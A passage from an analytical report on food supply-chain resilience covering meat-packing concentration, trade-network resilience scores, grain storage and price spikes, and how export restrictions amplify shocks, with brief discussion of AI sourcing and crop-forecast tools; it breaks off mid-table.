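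Large plants also cost less to run per animal. *Market Structure and Resilience of Food Supply Chains Under Extreme Events* (Hadachek, Ma and Sexton, 2023) uses an estimate that a beef plant's costs rise by 0.95% when its output rises by 1%. At that rate, a plant that doubles its output spends about 3.4% less on each animal. In 2019 the 22 largest of 670 American beef plants handled 71.7% of the cattle (Ma and Lusk, 2022, *Concentration and Resilience in the U.S. Meat Supply Chains*). Packers try to run these plants nearly full because their costs per animal are lowest then. If one closes, there are few alternative plants for its cattle, and those have little spare capacity.

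### A resilience score for trade

Wei and Zhou (2025), in *Dynamic structural resilience of international staple food trade networks*, borrowed a measure from ecology to score world trade in maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. A trade network is the set of countries that buy and sell a product and the amounts that flow between them. The score combines two quantities, efficiency and redundancy. Efficiency here means how fixed the trading partners are, and has nothing to do with cost. Redundancy means how much of each country's trade goes through other partners. The formulas are

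alpha = efficiency ÷ (efficiency + redundancy)

resilience = −alpha × ln(alpha),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Alpha runs from 0 to 1, and the score is zero at both ends. It peaks at about 0.37 when alpha is 1/e, also about 0.37, because the slope of the curve, −ln(alpha) − 1, is zero there.

Suppose exporter A sells 40 tonnes to importer X and 10 to importer Y, while exporter B sells 10 to X and 40 to Y. If the importers had no preferred suppliers, every flow would be 25 tonnes. Efficiency is the average of ln(actual flow/25), weighted by each flow's share of all trade: 0.8 × ln(40/25) + 0.2 × ln(10/25), or about 0.19.

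Redundancy depends on each flow's share of its exporter's sales times its share of its importer's purchases, which is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the large flows and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for the small ones. Redundancy is therefore 0.8 × ln(1/0.64) + 0.2 × ln(1/0.04) = 1.00. Alpha is 0.19 ÷ 1.19, or about 0.16, and the score is 0.29.

| Trade pattern (100 tonnes in total) | Alpha | Score | Supply lost by the worse-hit importer if A stops selling |
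|---|---|---|---|
| Each importer buys 50 from its own exporter | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Each buys 45 from one exporter and 5 from the other | 0.36 | 0.37 | 90% |
| Each buys 40 from one and 10 from the other | 0.16 | 0.29 | 80% |
| Each buys 25 from both | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| A is the only exporter and sells 50 to each | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Wei and Zhou define redundancy in two ways. Their derivation counts only the uncertainty about which exporter a shipment came from, which would give the 40–10 pattern a score of 0.36. Their formula for trade data, which the table uses, also counts the uncertainty about which importer the shipment went to.

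The score has serious faults as a measure of resilience. It is highest when each importer buys about nine-tenths of its grain from one country. An even split protects importers much better against the loss of an exporter, but it scores zero, the same as complete dependence. A market with a single exporter also has an alpha of zero. Wei and Zhou interpret this as "more redundant but more invulnerable", although both importers would lose all their imported grain if that exporter's harvest failed.

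There are reasons to score full diversification lower. A country that buys equally from every exporter, however distant, pays more for freight. *The Global Food Trade Network as a Complex Adaptive System*, a review by Li, Wu and Tu (2026), describes trade links as both a buffer against bad harvests at home and a channel for shocks from abroad. But the formula contains no prices, distances or shocks, so it cannot show when the drawbacks of diversification outweigh its benefits. The peak at 1/e comes from an equation proposed by the ecologist Robert Ulanowicz. Wei and Zhou did not test whether networks near the peak lost less trade in past crises.

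### Rice, wheat, maize and soybeans

Soybeans had the lowest score of the four staples. Wei and Zhou blame the concentration of exporters, since Brazil and the United States supplied about 87% of exports in 2022. That concentration is a reasonable worry, but soybeans score low because they have too much redundancy by Wei and Zhou's definition. Their score rose from 0.19 in 1986 to 0.22 in 1992 because efficiency rose, which puts alpha at only about 0.1. When two countries sell to nearly everyone, importers have much the same suppliers, so trading partners look flexible. Fifty exporters who each sold to everyone in equal proportions would also get a low score.

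The score also doesn't account for how much food is traded. Wei and Zhou recalculated the score after removing each country in turn. The soybean score rose when they removed Brazil, even though Brazil ships about half of all traded soybeans.

Scores for wheat and maize rose steadily from 1986 to 2022, and both crops came to depend less on any one country. In 1992, removing the country with the largest effect on each crop lowered the wheat score by 4.2% and the maize score by 5.5%. By 2022 the drops were 1.0% and 1.4%.

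Rice scored highest, close to the maximum, but this result calls for caution because Wei and Zhou list Argentina, Brazil and Ukraine as the three largest rice exporters in every year they show and leave out India and Thailand. Either the lists or the data contain an error. *Conditional effects of cross-product substitution on systemic risk* (2026) also finds the rice market highly concentrated, and Li and colleagues describe rice trade as brittle and wheat trade as robust. In simulations of harvest failures in major producing countries, *Import dependence and per capita production are main determinants* (2026) also ranks wheat as the most robust of the four.

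That study tested two remedies, larger reserves and changes in who trades with whom. Each brought only modest improvements overall. Changing trade partners helped rice more than larger reserves did, but for two of the four crops it helped little and could leave some vulnerable countries worse off.

*Structural robustness of the international food supply network under external shocks* (2025) finds that the network's density, the share of all possible links between countries that are in use, grew continuously from 1986 to 2022. Most of these links are tiny. Wei and Zhou could delete the smallest three-quarters of trading relationships without changing the score of any staple. A small link may still help in a shortage because the importer already knows the seller, but only if the seller has grain to spare.

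### Mapping the routes

The Global Food Twin is a computer model of how food moves between 3,787 regions worldwide by sea, rail, road and river. The Better Planet Laboratory at the University of Colorado Boulder built it with Earth Genome, a non-profit. In *Global Food Twin*, Kruse (2025) reports that about 9% of the regions account for 80% of the calories that move, and 1.2% supply half the world's grain. Half of all exports by volume travel in 0.13% of the model's 13.2 million flows.

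Kushank Bajaj, who developed the transport data, reported that about 9% of transport infrastructure carries 80% of food flows in some regions, according to the Center for Integrated Agricultural Systems' webinar summary, *Food Flows and Digital Twins*. Kruse gives the same percentages for producing regions and says only that transport is similarly concentrated, so one account may have confused the two. Bajaj also reported a preliminary finding that high-income regions rely on a smaller share of the infrastructure than low-income regions, which may make high-income regions more exposed if a particular link fails.

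Some of this concentration comes from the model, which calculates the cheapest flows between producers and consumers, while real traders may use a more expensive route because of a contract or habit. The regions also differ greatly in size, so a few large farming states would dominate any such list. Some figures are plainly wrong. For example, CU Boulder's *Where does your food come from?* attributes 17 gigatons of grain a year to the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, about six times the world's cereal harvest.

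The model can estimate how much less food arrives, or how much more it costs, when a link closes, but it does not simulate rerouting. A busy canal whose detour takes weeks is a much more serious weak point than a busy railway with a parallel line.

Bajaj's earlier work on Canada gives better evidence that concentrated supply affects prices. Canada imports about 60% of its vegetables. After extreme heat in the main growing regions abroad, Canadian lettuce prices rose by 35% on average and cauliflower prices by 29%, though apple prices fell by 8%. He argues that concentration matters more than dependence on imports. For staple grains, however, *Import dependence and per capita production are main determinants* finds that import dependence is one of the two factors most closely associated with how well a country withstands shocks. Both views may be right, since lettuce spoils quickly and must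 come from wherever it is in season, while grain can be stored.

### When the slaughterhouses closed

In August 2019 a fire closed a Kansas beef plant that had about 5% of American capacity, and the gap between what farmers received for cattle and what shops paid for beef widened sharply. In April and May 2020, Covid-19 among workers idled roughly 40% of the country's beef and pork capacity. American cattle slaughter was 34.8% lower at the end of April than a year earlier, and beef production over nine weeks was down 17.9%, according to *Beef supply chains and the impact of the COVID-19 pandemic*. In Canada, slaughter fell by almost 60%. Rude (2021), in *COVID‐19 and the Canadian cattle/beef sector*, reports that wholesale beef prices more than doubled while prices for slaughter-ready cattle fell by a third.

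When a plant closes, farmers cannot sell their animals and shops cannot supply their customers. JBS's plants caught up within days after the 2021 cyber-attack, but the 2020 closures lasted for weeks and hit many companies at once. Some pig farmers had to kill animals that no plant could take.

Ma and Lusk used a model of the beef industry to test whether it needed more small plants, as many politicians had concluded. Every plant in the model had the same chance of closing. They compared the actual mix of 670 plants to an industry of 22,000 small plants and one of 30 large plants, all with about the same total output in normal times. At a 30% chance of closure, output fell by about 30% on average in all three cases.

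Losses were more predictable with more plants. With 22,000 plants, almost exactly 30% close every time. With 30 plants, there is about an 8% chance that more than 40% close, but also a 16% chance that no more than 20% do. Many small plants therefore reduce the risk of a very large loss, while a few large plants offer a better chance of a small one. The small-plant industry also had higher costs, and at this level of risk the combined gains of consumers, farmers and packers were about 10% lower than with 30 large plants.

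In Ma and Lusk's model, plants close independently of one another, which favours small plants. But a virus or a power cut can close hundreds of small plants in one region at once, and their losses would then not average out.

Spare capacity made much more difference than plant size. When Ma and Lusk let the plants that stayed open raise their output at higher cost, as some did in 2020 by running weekend shifts, the average loss of output fell from 29.8% to 16.6%. With the actual mix of plants, the chance of losing more than a fifth of output dropped to zero.

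Hadachek and colleagues studied the same problem, focusing on prices and competition. Their model includes farmers, consumers, and companies that both process and sell meat. They simulated 100,000 extreme events in which, on average, a quarter of the plants closed while farmers' costs rose and shoppers stocked up. They linked these shocks because in 2020 American beef sales rose as much as 45% above normal while slaughter fell as much as 32% below normal. Shocks that were more closely linked caused more disruption.

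They measured efficiency by each group's average surplus, which for consumers is the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid. They measured resilience by how much that surplus varied from one event to another, relative to its average.

More competition between processors improved both measures for farmers and consumers. Adding plants helped mainly where a few companies had a lot of power over prices, by weakening that power. With market power held constant, extra plants lowered everyone's average surplus because each plant handled less meat. Caps on price rises caused shortages in competitive markets but could raise output where processors had more power.

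In a model that assumed 23% higher farm costs in a second farming region, the losses from opening that region outweighed the protection it gave. Where processors had the most power, consumers' average surplus fell by up to 15% and farmers' by nearly 10%. Farmers' surplus became about 10% steadier, but consumers' became 5% more variable, partly because the measure compares swings with average surplus, and the average fell proportionally more than the swings did. A shopper who mainly fears empty shelves might still prefer two regions. The model also leaves out international trade, so it is less informative about countries that import much of their food.

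In UW–Madison AAE's *Making food supply chains more resilient*, Hadachek advises staying flexible. Before the pandemic, some California farmers grew lettuce only for restaurants, and they struggled badly when the restaurants closed. They have since learned to switch between buyers.

Companies can also cut capacity when supplies are short. In August 2026 the meat company Tyson, citing a shortage of cattle, said it would close two beef facilities and try to sell a third (Compton, 2026, *Tyson Foods to close 2 facilities, pursue sale of another*). One of the plants affected, in Joslin, Illinois, can slaughter 3,000 animals a day (AgriNews, 2026, *Tyson shutters Illinois beef facility*). Half-empty plants are expensive to keep, but their spare capacity would be needed if another plant burned down.

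### Whether AI adds to concentration

AI did not start this process. According to Ma and Lusk, concentration in American meat-packing rose sharply between the 1960s and the 1990s, and Tyson blamed its closures on the cattle shortage. AI tools that choose suppliers and routes could still increase concentration by making prices easier to compare.

Suppose ten grocers can choose between 20 mills. If each grocer calls three mills at random, each has a 15% chance of reaching the cheapest one, so on average that mill gets one or two of the ten grocers. If software gets prices from all 20 mills, all ten grocers choose the cheapest one until it is full. The best evidence for this effect is indirect. The cheapest flows in the Global Food Twin and the plans that linear programming produces are both highly concentrated, but neither shows what buyers do once they have AI.

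The same software would help when the cheapest mill closed, because it would already have prices from the other 19. Kruse suggests that food companies could use the Global Food Twin to find safer suppliers. But Development Seed (2026), the company that built most of the web application, describes it as mainly a tool for exploration and lists finding alternative sources of food among its possible future uses. In one practical case, a truckers' association in British Columbia has used Bajaj's map of Canadian food flows to argue for more resilient infrastructure. This shows that better information can help people see a weak point, but not that buyers then pay for a second supplier.

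AI could make it easier to switch suppliers at first but harder later, because mills that get no orders may close. The same can happen when many buyers rely on the same algorithm.

None of these studies compares buyers before and after they adopted AI sourcing tools, so the size of either effect is unknown. Researchers could measure both from companies' purchase records by checking whether the largest supplier's share rose after adoption and how many of the suppliers that lost orders were still in business five years later.

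## How grain stocks decide the size of a price shock

Buyers can usually replace a closed mill or port with another, but when harvests fail in several exporting countries at once, their main alternative is grain stored from earlier years. The size of these stocks largely determines whether the price rises by a tenth or doubles. Economists explain this with the storage model, which Gustafson proposed in 1958 and Brian Wright, Jeffrey Williams, Angus Deaton and Guy Laroque later developed.

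### Why prices jump up but not down

A trader who stores wheat for a year pays for the storage and for interest on the money spent. If wheat costs $200 a tonne, storage costs $10 and interest is 5%, the trader breaks even if the price next year is (200 + 10) × 1.05, or $220.50. Wright (2009), in *International grain reserves and other instruments to address volatility in grain markets*, shows that competition between traders leads to one of two outcomes:

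price now + storage cost = expected price next year ÷ (1 + interest rate), if traders hold stock

price now + storage cost ≥ expected price next year ÷ (1 + interest rate), if they hold none.

After a good harvest, wheat is cheap and traders expect the price to rise. They buy and store it until today's price is so high that storing more would bring no extra profit, which keeps the price from collapsing. After a bad harvest, wheat might cost $260 while traders expect $200 next year. Storing it would lose money, so they sell everything they have.

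Grain stocks cannot fall below zero, because nobody can borrow grain from the next harvest. Once the stores are empty, the price has to rise until people use less. In *On the Behaviour of Commodity Prices*, Deaton and Laroque (1992) studied thirteen commodities and traced their rare but violent price rises to this limit on stocks.

Even when grain stores are effectively empty, they hold the pipeline stock that keeps mills running. Wright estimates this stock at close to 20% of a year's use. The stocks-to-use ratio is the grain in store at the end of a season divided by a year's use, so by his estimate a ratio of 20% means almost no spare grain.

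The size of the price rise depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the amount people use when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is −0.1, a 10% price rise cuts use by 1%. Suppose the harvest is 3% short and there is no spare stock. Use must fall by 3%, so the price must rise by 3 ÷ 0.1, or 30%. If traders release stocks equal to 2% of a year's use, people have to cut their use by only 1%, and the price rises by 10%.

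| Harvest shortfall | Price rise with no spare stock | Price rise with spare stock worth 2% of use |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0% |
| 2% | 20% | 0% |
| 3% | 30% | 10% |
| 5% | 50% | 30% |

The table simplifies in two ways. If the elasticity stays at −0.1 as the price climbs, the price must rise 36%, not 30%, to cut use by 3%. Traders also hold back some grain in case the next harvest fails too, so the price would rise a little even in the rows that show zero.

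Estimates from real markets are close to this example. *War in Ukraine* (Legrand, 2022) uses an elasticity of −0.089 for the world's four main crops (maize, rice, soybeans and wheat), measured in calories. At that elasticity, a 2.5% shortfall without stocks would raise prices by 28%. Prices can also rise much more. Wright notes that in 1972–73, when spare stocks were almost gone, world wheat production fell by less than 2% and the annual price more than doubled. With an elasticity of −0.1, the price would have risen by about 20%, so either demand responded far less or something besides the harvest pushed prices up.

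Demand for grain responds weakly to price because people who live on grain will give up other things first, including health care and schooling. Livestock farmers do feed their animals less, and the poorest consumers eat less because they have little else to give up.

### Three price rises

The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's index of world food prices more than doubled between 2005 and the summer of 2008, and the price of one type of American wheat tripled between the spring of 2007 and the following winter. Wright explains that demand had been growing faster than supply for years, as incomes rose in China and India and American ethanol makers bought more maize. Then a long Australian drought, higher oil prices and a series of export bans hit a market with little grain to spare.

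Just before prices took off in 2006, world stocks-to-use ratios for wheat, maize and rice were all at their lowest in more than 20 years, according to Dawe (2009), in *The Unimportance of “Low” World Grain Stocks for Recent World Price Increases*. Dawe did not blame low stocks for the price increases, because most of the fall had happened in China, which traded little grain and did not seem to manage its stocks in response to world prices. In the rest of the world, ratios were not especially low before or during the crisis.

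The second price rise surprised people who had been watching stocks. In September 2010, after wheat prices jumped, Ali (2010), in *Is Another Food Crisis on the Horizon?*, judged a repeat of 2007–08 unlikely because world grain stocks were relatively high and oil was relatively cheap, but warned that more bad weather or policy changes could alter this. After a succession of droughts and a Russian export ban, world wheat prices doubled, and food prices peaked in 2011. Maximo Torero, an economist now at FAO, later told Circle of Blue that historically low stocks had played a crucial role in the instability of 2007–11. Stocks that look adequate in one season may therefore be a poor guide to the next.

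By 2015 governments and traders had rebuilt their stocks. An FAO economist told Reuters that reserves could cover unexpected shortfalls (*Threat of food crisis seen fading as grain stocks climb*, 2015).

Stocks were low again by early 2022. Legrand calculated that the ratio for the four main crops was 18%, close to its 2008 level, and prices were already climbing before Russia invaded Ukraine. He then used the elasticity to infer from prices how much supply traders expected to lose. In the three weeks after 18 February, the price of a calorie for delivery late in the year rose by 12%, which implied a loss of about 1.1% of world supply. By late May it was up 23%, which implied 2.1%. Ukraine normally produced 2.3% of the world's calories from these crops, so by then traders were pricing grain almost as if Ukraine's whole harvest would be lost.

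The loss turned out to be smaller than feared, or other farmers made up for it. Prices later fell, and about three years after the invasion they were close to five-year lows, according to The Economist's *How grain has gone from famine to feast*. The article partly credits very good harvests in Russia, Australia and elsewhere.

The Heinrich Böll Foundation (2024), a German political foundation, disputes that stocks had much to do with the price rise. It points out that FAO's index rose from 98.1 in 2019 to 144.7 in 2022, although the world had practically no shortage of food or of stocks. Part of the disagreement is about which stocks count, since a world total includes grain that importers cannot buy. In the storage model, the price can also rise while stocks are plentiful, because traders who expect a worse shortage next year keep their grain.

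### How well low stocks predict price spikes

Legrand compared prices and stocks from 1961 onward and counted a spike whenever the price was more than 24% above its trend. Every spike except the one in 1995–96 came when the stocks-to-use ratio was below about 20%. In seven of the years, supply fell at least 3.3% below its trend, but prices spiked in only two of them, 1974 and 2012. In the other five, prices stayed near their trend, as the storage model predicts when traders have grain to release.

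Low stocks are therefore almost necessary for a price spike, but not sufficient. Every spike also came with a surge in demand. The Economist reported that wheat stocks had looked alarmingly low for years before 2025, yet good harvests kept the market calm. Legrand's 20% threshold may also be less reliable for the next spike, because there have been few spikes since 1961 and he tested the threshold on the same history he used to find it.

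Grain prices tend to be higher when stocks are low, even if Chinese stocks are excluded. Bobenrieth, Wright and Zeng left them out, as Dawe had recommended, and compared the stocks-to-use ratio with prices after removing long-run trends. For calories from wheat, maize and rice combined, *Stocks-to-Use Ratios and Prices as Indicators of Vulnerability to Spikes* reports a correlation of −0.58, which means the ratio accounts for only about a third of the variation in prices. The researchers suggest using the ratio as a warning sign in years when the price itself gives no cause for concern.

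Matthieu Stigler and Adam Prakash studied 24 years of daily American wheat prices in a chapter of Prakash's *Safeguarding food security in volatile global markets* (2011). They found two market states, a calm one and a turbulent one in which daily swings were roughly five times as wide. In the turbulent state, bad news about supply widened the swings further, while good news had no clear effect. Turbulence was more likely when the US Department of Agriculture forecast low stocks, but the link was weak. A ten-point fall in the forecast ratio raised the chance of turbulence by only about 2.6 percentage points, and some turbulent periods came when stocks were high.

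Economists have long disagreed about why a high price tends to last into the next year. Deaton and Laroque's *Competitive Storage and Commodity Price Dynamics* (1996) concluded that storage alone could not explain it. *The empirical relevance of the competitive storage model* (2011), by Cafiero, Bobenrieth and colleagues, argued that it could if the model's prices varied as much as real ones do.

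Earlier tests of storage's role used only price data. *The Role of Storage in Commodity Markets* (Gouel and Legrand, 2022) also used data on harvests and consumption. It found that storage explained 42% of the persistence in grain prices, long-run price trends about a third, and lasting changes in demand about a fifth. The model reproduced most features of the grain market, but its prices followed harvests and consumption much more closely than real prices do, so other forces must also move grain prices.

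Grain stocks can't cover a lasting loss of harvest for long, because traders have no surplus with which to refill them. Bondarenko's *Shockwaves from Ukraine* (2025) uses a storage model of wheat and maize to simulate a permanent loss of harvested land. A 1% loss raises the price trend by 4%, and a 2% loss raises it by more than 10% within three years. These rises are smaller than those in the one-year example because farmers and consumers have time to adjust.

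### World stocks in 2026

World grain stocks are large. In February, FAO (2026) forecast that they would grow by 7.8% to a record by the end of the 2025/26 season, bringing the stocks-to-use ratio to 31.8%, its highest since 2001. In its November 2026 brief, FAO forecasts a ratio of 32.4% for 2026/27, with roughly 960 million tonnes in store.

The FAO food price index averaged 132.0 in November 2026, up 5.4% from a year earlier (FAO, 2026). That was 17.6% below its peak in the last crisis, about 160 in March 2022, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Food Prices Extend Monthly Fall in November* (2026).

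World grain slack has therefore grown while companies adopted AI. This is evidence against the idea that AI is running down food stocks everywhere. The increase came mainly from record harvests of wheat, maize and rice. Farmers, grain traders and governments hold most of the world's grain, and retailers' ordering software does not control it, so the figures don't show how AI affected supermarkets' stocks of flour.

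Large stocks also do not mean that the market has become safer. The Agricultural Market Information System, which the G20 countries created in 2011 after the earlier price rises, warned in February that this conclusion would be "misguided". It attributed the recent calm to good harvests, working supply chains and enough fertilizer. Within months, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had disrupted fertilizer supplies.

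### Whose grain it is

Much of the latest increase in stocks would not help importers in a shock. FAO's *Food Outlook* (2026) reports that wheat is piling up in Russia and Ukraine because disruptions are holding back exports. FAO expects world wheat trade to shrink by 8.6% this season. Wheat stuck in Ukraine still counts toward the world stocks-to-use ratio, but a miller in Egypt cannot buy it.

If China's share of cereal stocks is close to the 49% that farmdoc daily estimates for grain and oilseeds together, the rest of the world has stocks equal to about 17% of a year's world use, and some of that is pipeline stock. Wright notes that in 2008 the Chinese government kept its substantial stocks at home, although the country seemed to have enough. Japan also had rice that it had imported under trade rules and never meant to eat, but negotiators failed to arrange its sale to desperate importers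 in time.

Chinese stocks still help other countries a little, because China can draw on them after a bad harvest instead of competing for imports. This avoids extra demand on the world market but doesn't add supply, as an exporter does when it sells from its stores.

Stocks in exporting countries are the most useful to importers, but there is less information about their size. Glauber estimated that countries without public stockholding programmes held at most about a third of the world's wheat stocks in 2022/23. He wrote on Food Security Portal in 2023 that tight stocks left little cushion against a poor harvest. The world ratio has risen since then, but that doesn't show how much exporters' spare stocks have grown.

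The United States, a major exporter, may also have limited room to store more grain. Its storage capacity has stayed about the same while harvests have grown, and major crops filled 80% of on-farm storage on 1 December 2025, according to Pro Farmer's *A grain-storage mystery*. If storage is full after a very good harvest, farmers have to sell more of the crop right away, which leaves less for a bad year.

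### Why rice looks weaker

Judged by stocks alone, rice should be the safest of the main grains. FAO expects rice stocks of 216.5 million tonnes at the end of the season, the second-highest level on record. That is about 39% of a year's use, a higher share than for cereals overall.

But FAO forecasts that the rice harvest will fall by 2.5% to 552.0 million tonnes, the first fall in four seasons, because rice earns farmers too little and El Niño has brought bad weather. People will use about 558.8 million tonnes, so about 7 million must come from stocks. The stocks could cover a gap of that size many times over, yet FAO's rice price index rose by 4.8% in November while its index for all cereals fell by 2.8%. Torero called the outlook relatively encouraging for maize and, to some extent, for wheat, but not for rice.

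One reason is that little rice is traded internationally. Legrand reports that only 9% of the rice crop is exported, compared with 15% of maize and 25% of wheat. If a large exporter stops selling, importers compete for a small supply, however much rice is stored in Asia. In 2008 rice had the largest price spike of the major grains, even though the trouble began with a poor wheat harvest in India.

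Stock figures are a poorer guide to the price of rice than to the prices of maize and wheat. In the comparison by Bobenrieth and colleagues, the correlation between a crop's stocks outside China and its own price was −0.50 for maize and −0.40 for wheat, but only −0.17 for rice. Governments' decisions about whether to sell probably matter more for rice than the amount in storage.

### Whether better crop forecasts would shrink stocks

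Traders store grain partly because they don't know how large the next harvest will be. They could find out sooner with AI that estimates yields from satellite images. The flour shop cut its safety stock when its sales forecast improved, and grain traders might do the same with a better harvest forecast.

Gouel (2020), in *The Value of Public Information in Storable Commodity Markets*, tested this idea for soybeans, though not with AI. He built a monthly storage model of the world market with two harvests a year, one in the United States and one in Argentina and Brazil. In one version, traders learned nothing about a crop until harvest. In the other, they received news every month. He based the size of this news on how much the US Department of Agriculture usually revises its forecasts.

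With the monthly news, traders held 2% less stock on average and about 15% less just before each harvest, when stocks are lowest. Very high prices still became rarer, because traders responded to bad news by holding grain back months before the harvest, so people used a little less for a long time instead of much less all at once. Prices swung about 15% more widely just before the American harvest, but about 3% less over the whole year.

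For shocks that can be forecast, the information more than made up for the smaller soybean stocks. This is evidence that smaller stocks don't always mean more fragility.

Gouel's results also suggest how much AI could still add. He modeled a case in which traders knew the exact size of the crop one month after planting, which no AI is likely to achieve. The gain to society was 0.062% of the value of a year's consumption, compared with 0.038% for existing forecasts. Most of the gain came from lower storage costs. If stocks fell in proportion to those savings, perfect forecasts would cut average stocks by about 3%, compared with 2% for existing forecasts. Forecasts early in the season could still improve, since the department's August forecast of the American soybean crop is typically off by about 6%, and its November forecast by less than 2%.

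The model does not include wars, port closures or export bans, and crop forecasts give no warning of them. Suppose that, without forecasts, traders would hold spare stock worth 4% of a year's use before the harvest. Cutting that stock by 15% would remove 0.6% of a year's use. At an elasticity of −0.1, a supply loss large enough to empty the stores would then raise the price by about 6 percentage points more than it would have without the cut.

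Nobody seems to have measured whether traders who use AI crop forecasts store less grain. In the nearest recent work, Qayum and Janzen (2025) studied how the tone of world news affects the maize and soybean markets. News shocks changed how much traders expected prices to swing, but had no consistent effect on the benefit of storing grain. This suggests that traders don't change their stocks with every headline, but the result may not apply to AI forecasts, because a general measure of news is very different from an accurate estimate of the next harvest.

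The timing of a shock would also matter. In Gouel's model, stocks are lowest in September and October, before the American harvest, and in February and March, before the South American one. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, during the second of these periods.

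## How export restrictions enlarge a shock

Stored grain helps importers only if governments let it leave the country. An export restriction is a ban, quota, tax or licence that limits sales abroad. Importing governments often respond to high prices by cutting import tariffs or subsidising food, so shoppers pay only part of the increase. Export restrictions and these responses are all forms of price insulation, trade measures that limit how much of a world price change reaches domestic buyers and sellers. They protect the country that uses them and push the price up for everyone else.

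### The arithmetic of insulation

Suppose a drought cuts the world's wheat supply by 2%. With open trade, the price rises until lower use and extra sales from farms and stores together make up the 2%. Let e be the percentage of the world's supply that a 1% price rise frees in this way. If e is 0.2, the price has to rise by 2 ÷ 0.2, or 10%. (The storage examples used 0.1, but that figure covered only lower use.)

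Now suppose every government lets through only half of any change in the world price. When the world price goes up by 10%, domestic prices go up by 5%, which closes only half the gap. The world price has to keep rising until domestic prices are up by 10%, and that takes a rise of 20%. In general,

world price rise = s ÷ (e × t),

where s is the shortfall and t is the share of the world price change that governments let through. Domestic prices rise by t times this amount, which is s ÷ e, or 10%, whatever the value of t. If all governments insulate equally, their shoppers pay exactly what they would have paid anyway, while the world price moves twice as far. Its variance, which depends on the square of the swings, is four times as large.

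The formula comes from Martin and Anderson's *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms* (2011). They cite earlier estimates that governments let through about half of short-run changes in the prices of staples such as rice and wheat, so t = 0.5 is realistic. They also analyzed a proposed trade rule that would let developing countries offset 85% of a fall in import prices with extra duties. If every country did this, t would be 0.15, and any shock would move the world price 6.7 times as far as under open trade.

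Governments act differently. If consumers and farmers respond equally to price in every country, t is the average across countries, weighted by how much each consumes. The table applies this to the 2% shortfall.

| What governments do | World price rise | Price rise in countries that insulate | Price rise in countries that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| None insulates | 10% | – | 10% |
| A country with 1% of world consumption blocks the whole rise | 10.1% | 0% | 10.1% |
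| Countries with half of consumption block the whole rise | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Countries with three-quarters of consumption block the whole rise | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| All let half of the rise through | 20% | 10% | – |

A country with 1% of consumption spares its own shoppers a 10% price rise and adds a tenth of a percentage point to the rise everyone else faces, so acting looks easy. Once countries with half of consumption have acted, a government that stays out exposes its people to a 20% rise, and the case for joining in is twice as strong. But they can't all avoid the rise, because somebody has to use less wheat. Martin and Anderson compare this to a crowd standing up in a stadium, where nobody gets a better view and anyone still seated has a worse one.

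Insulation also moves money between countries. Suppose wheat cost $200 a tonne before the drought and every government lets half of the rise through. The world price goes to $240 and domestic prices to $220. An importing government covers the $20 difference with a subsidy or a lower tariff. The same $20 goes to the exporting country's treasury as export tax, or to whoever holds the export licences. Domestic prices would also have been $220 with open trade, so the importing country's taxpayers have given the exporting country $20 a tonne without making wheat any cheaper at home.

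Exporting countries can therefore gain as a group from restrictions, up to a point. A price of $220 instead of $240 gives farmers less reason to plant and consumers less reason to economize. Martin and Anderson show that the resulting losses grow with the square of the export tax while the gain from a better export price grows roughly in line with it, so a high enough tax leaves the exporters worse off too.

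International trade rules do little to prevent this. The 1995 agreement that set up the World Trade Organization (WTO) banned some kinds of import duty that vary with the world price. But it left most tariff ceilings far above the rates countries charged, so governments could still raise and lower tariffs widely, and it put no effective limits on export restrictions. Martin and Anderson proposed that countries agree collectively to insulate their domestic markets less from world prices. In the 15 years since, governments have continued to restrict exports in every price shock.

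### How much insulation added in 2006–08

More than a dozen countries restricted exports in 2007–08. Arita and Glauber, in *Will the Iran crisis lead to another round of food price spikes?*, name India, Vietnam, Egypt, China, Russia, Argentina, Ukraine and Kazakhstan among them. To measure the combined effect of these and other insulating policies, Martin and Anderson divided the price each country's farmers received by the world price, then averaged this ratio across countries, weighted by consumption. For rice, the average fell from 1.33 in 2005 to 0.72 in 2008, a drop of 46%, because domestic prices rose far less than the world price. For wheat, it fell from 1.19 to 0.86, or 28%.

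The calculation assumes that farmers couldn't grow more within the period and that demand responds equally to price everywhere. A 46% fall in the ratio of domestic to world prices then adds about 46% to the world price. The world price of rice rose by 127%, so other causes must have added about 55% (1.46 × 1.55 ≈ 2.27). Insulation's share of the rise is then 46 ÷ (46 + 55), or 45%. For wheat, whose price rose by 114%, the same steps give a share of 29%, usually rounded to 30%.

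These published estimates are rough, and by the following calculation they are too low. If domestic prices stay the same while the ratio of domestic to world prices falls by 46%, the world price has to rise by 85% (1/0.54 ≈ 1.85). Using 85% in the same calculation would attribute almost four-fifths of the rise in rice prices to insulation. The corresponding share for wheat would be about two-fifths.

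Martin and Anderson's method can also overstate the effect of policy. The ratio falls when a price rise takes months to travel from the port to the village, and the method counts that delay as policy. The data were also weaker for developing countries after 2004. Domestic prices were missing for some of them, so the researchers had to extend older figures with less reliable sources. The evidence does establish that insulation was a large cause of the price rise, and a larger one for rice than for wheat.

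Asian governments benefited from insulating their markets, as domestic wheat prices rose much less in Asia than in Africa or Latin America. This matches the rows of the table where only some countries act. Governments in rich countries had mostly stopped insulating. Their ratio for rice fell by 45% between 1973 and 1974 but by only 8% between 2007 and 2008. This hardly helped the rice market, because rich countries consume only about 3% of the world's rice, though they consume 27% of its wheat.

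### Bans since 2010

Russia banned grain exports from August 2010 to July 2011 after a severe drought. Arita and Glauber estimate that the export market lost 14–15 million tonnes of wheat, roughly a tenth of world wheat trade. They add that the drought would have cut Russian exports substantially even without a ban, so the ban caused only part of the loss.

In 2022, export restrictions spread across many foods. Indonesia, which supplies more than half of the world's palm oil exports, stopped exporting it for about three weeks from late April. India banned wheat exports in May after a heatwave damaged its crop. At the peak that spring, restrictions affected about 17% of the calories traded between countries, according to the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI).

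India caused the next shock by itself. It supplied about 40% of the world's rice exports, and in July 2023 it banned exports of non-basmati white rice, about a quarter of what it shipped. It soon added a 20% export duty on parboiled rice. FAO's rice price index reached its highest level in 15 years that August, and India didn't lift the ban until September 2024.

| Restriction | Share of trade affected |
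|---|---|
| Russia, grain, 2010–11 | About a tenth of world wheat trade, part of which the drought would have removed anyway |
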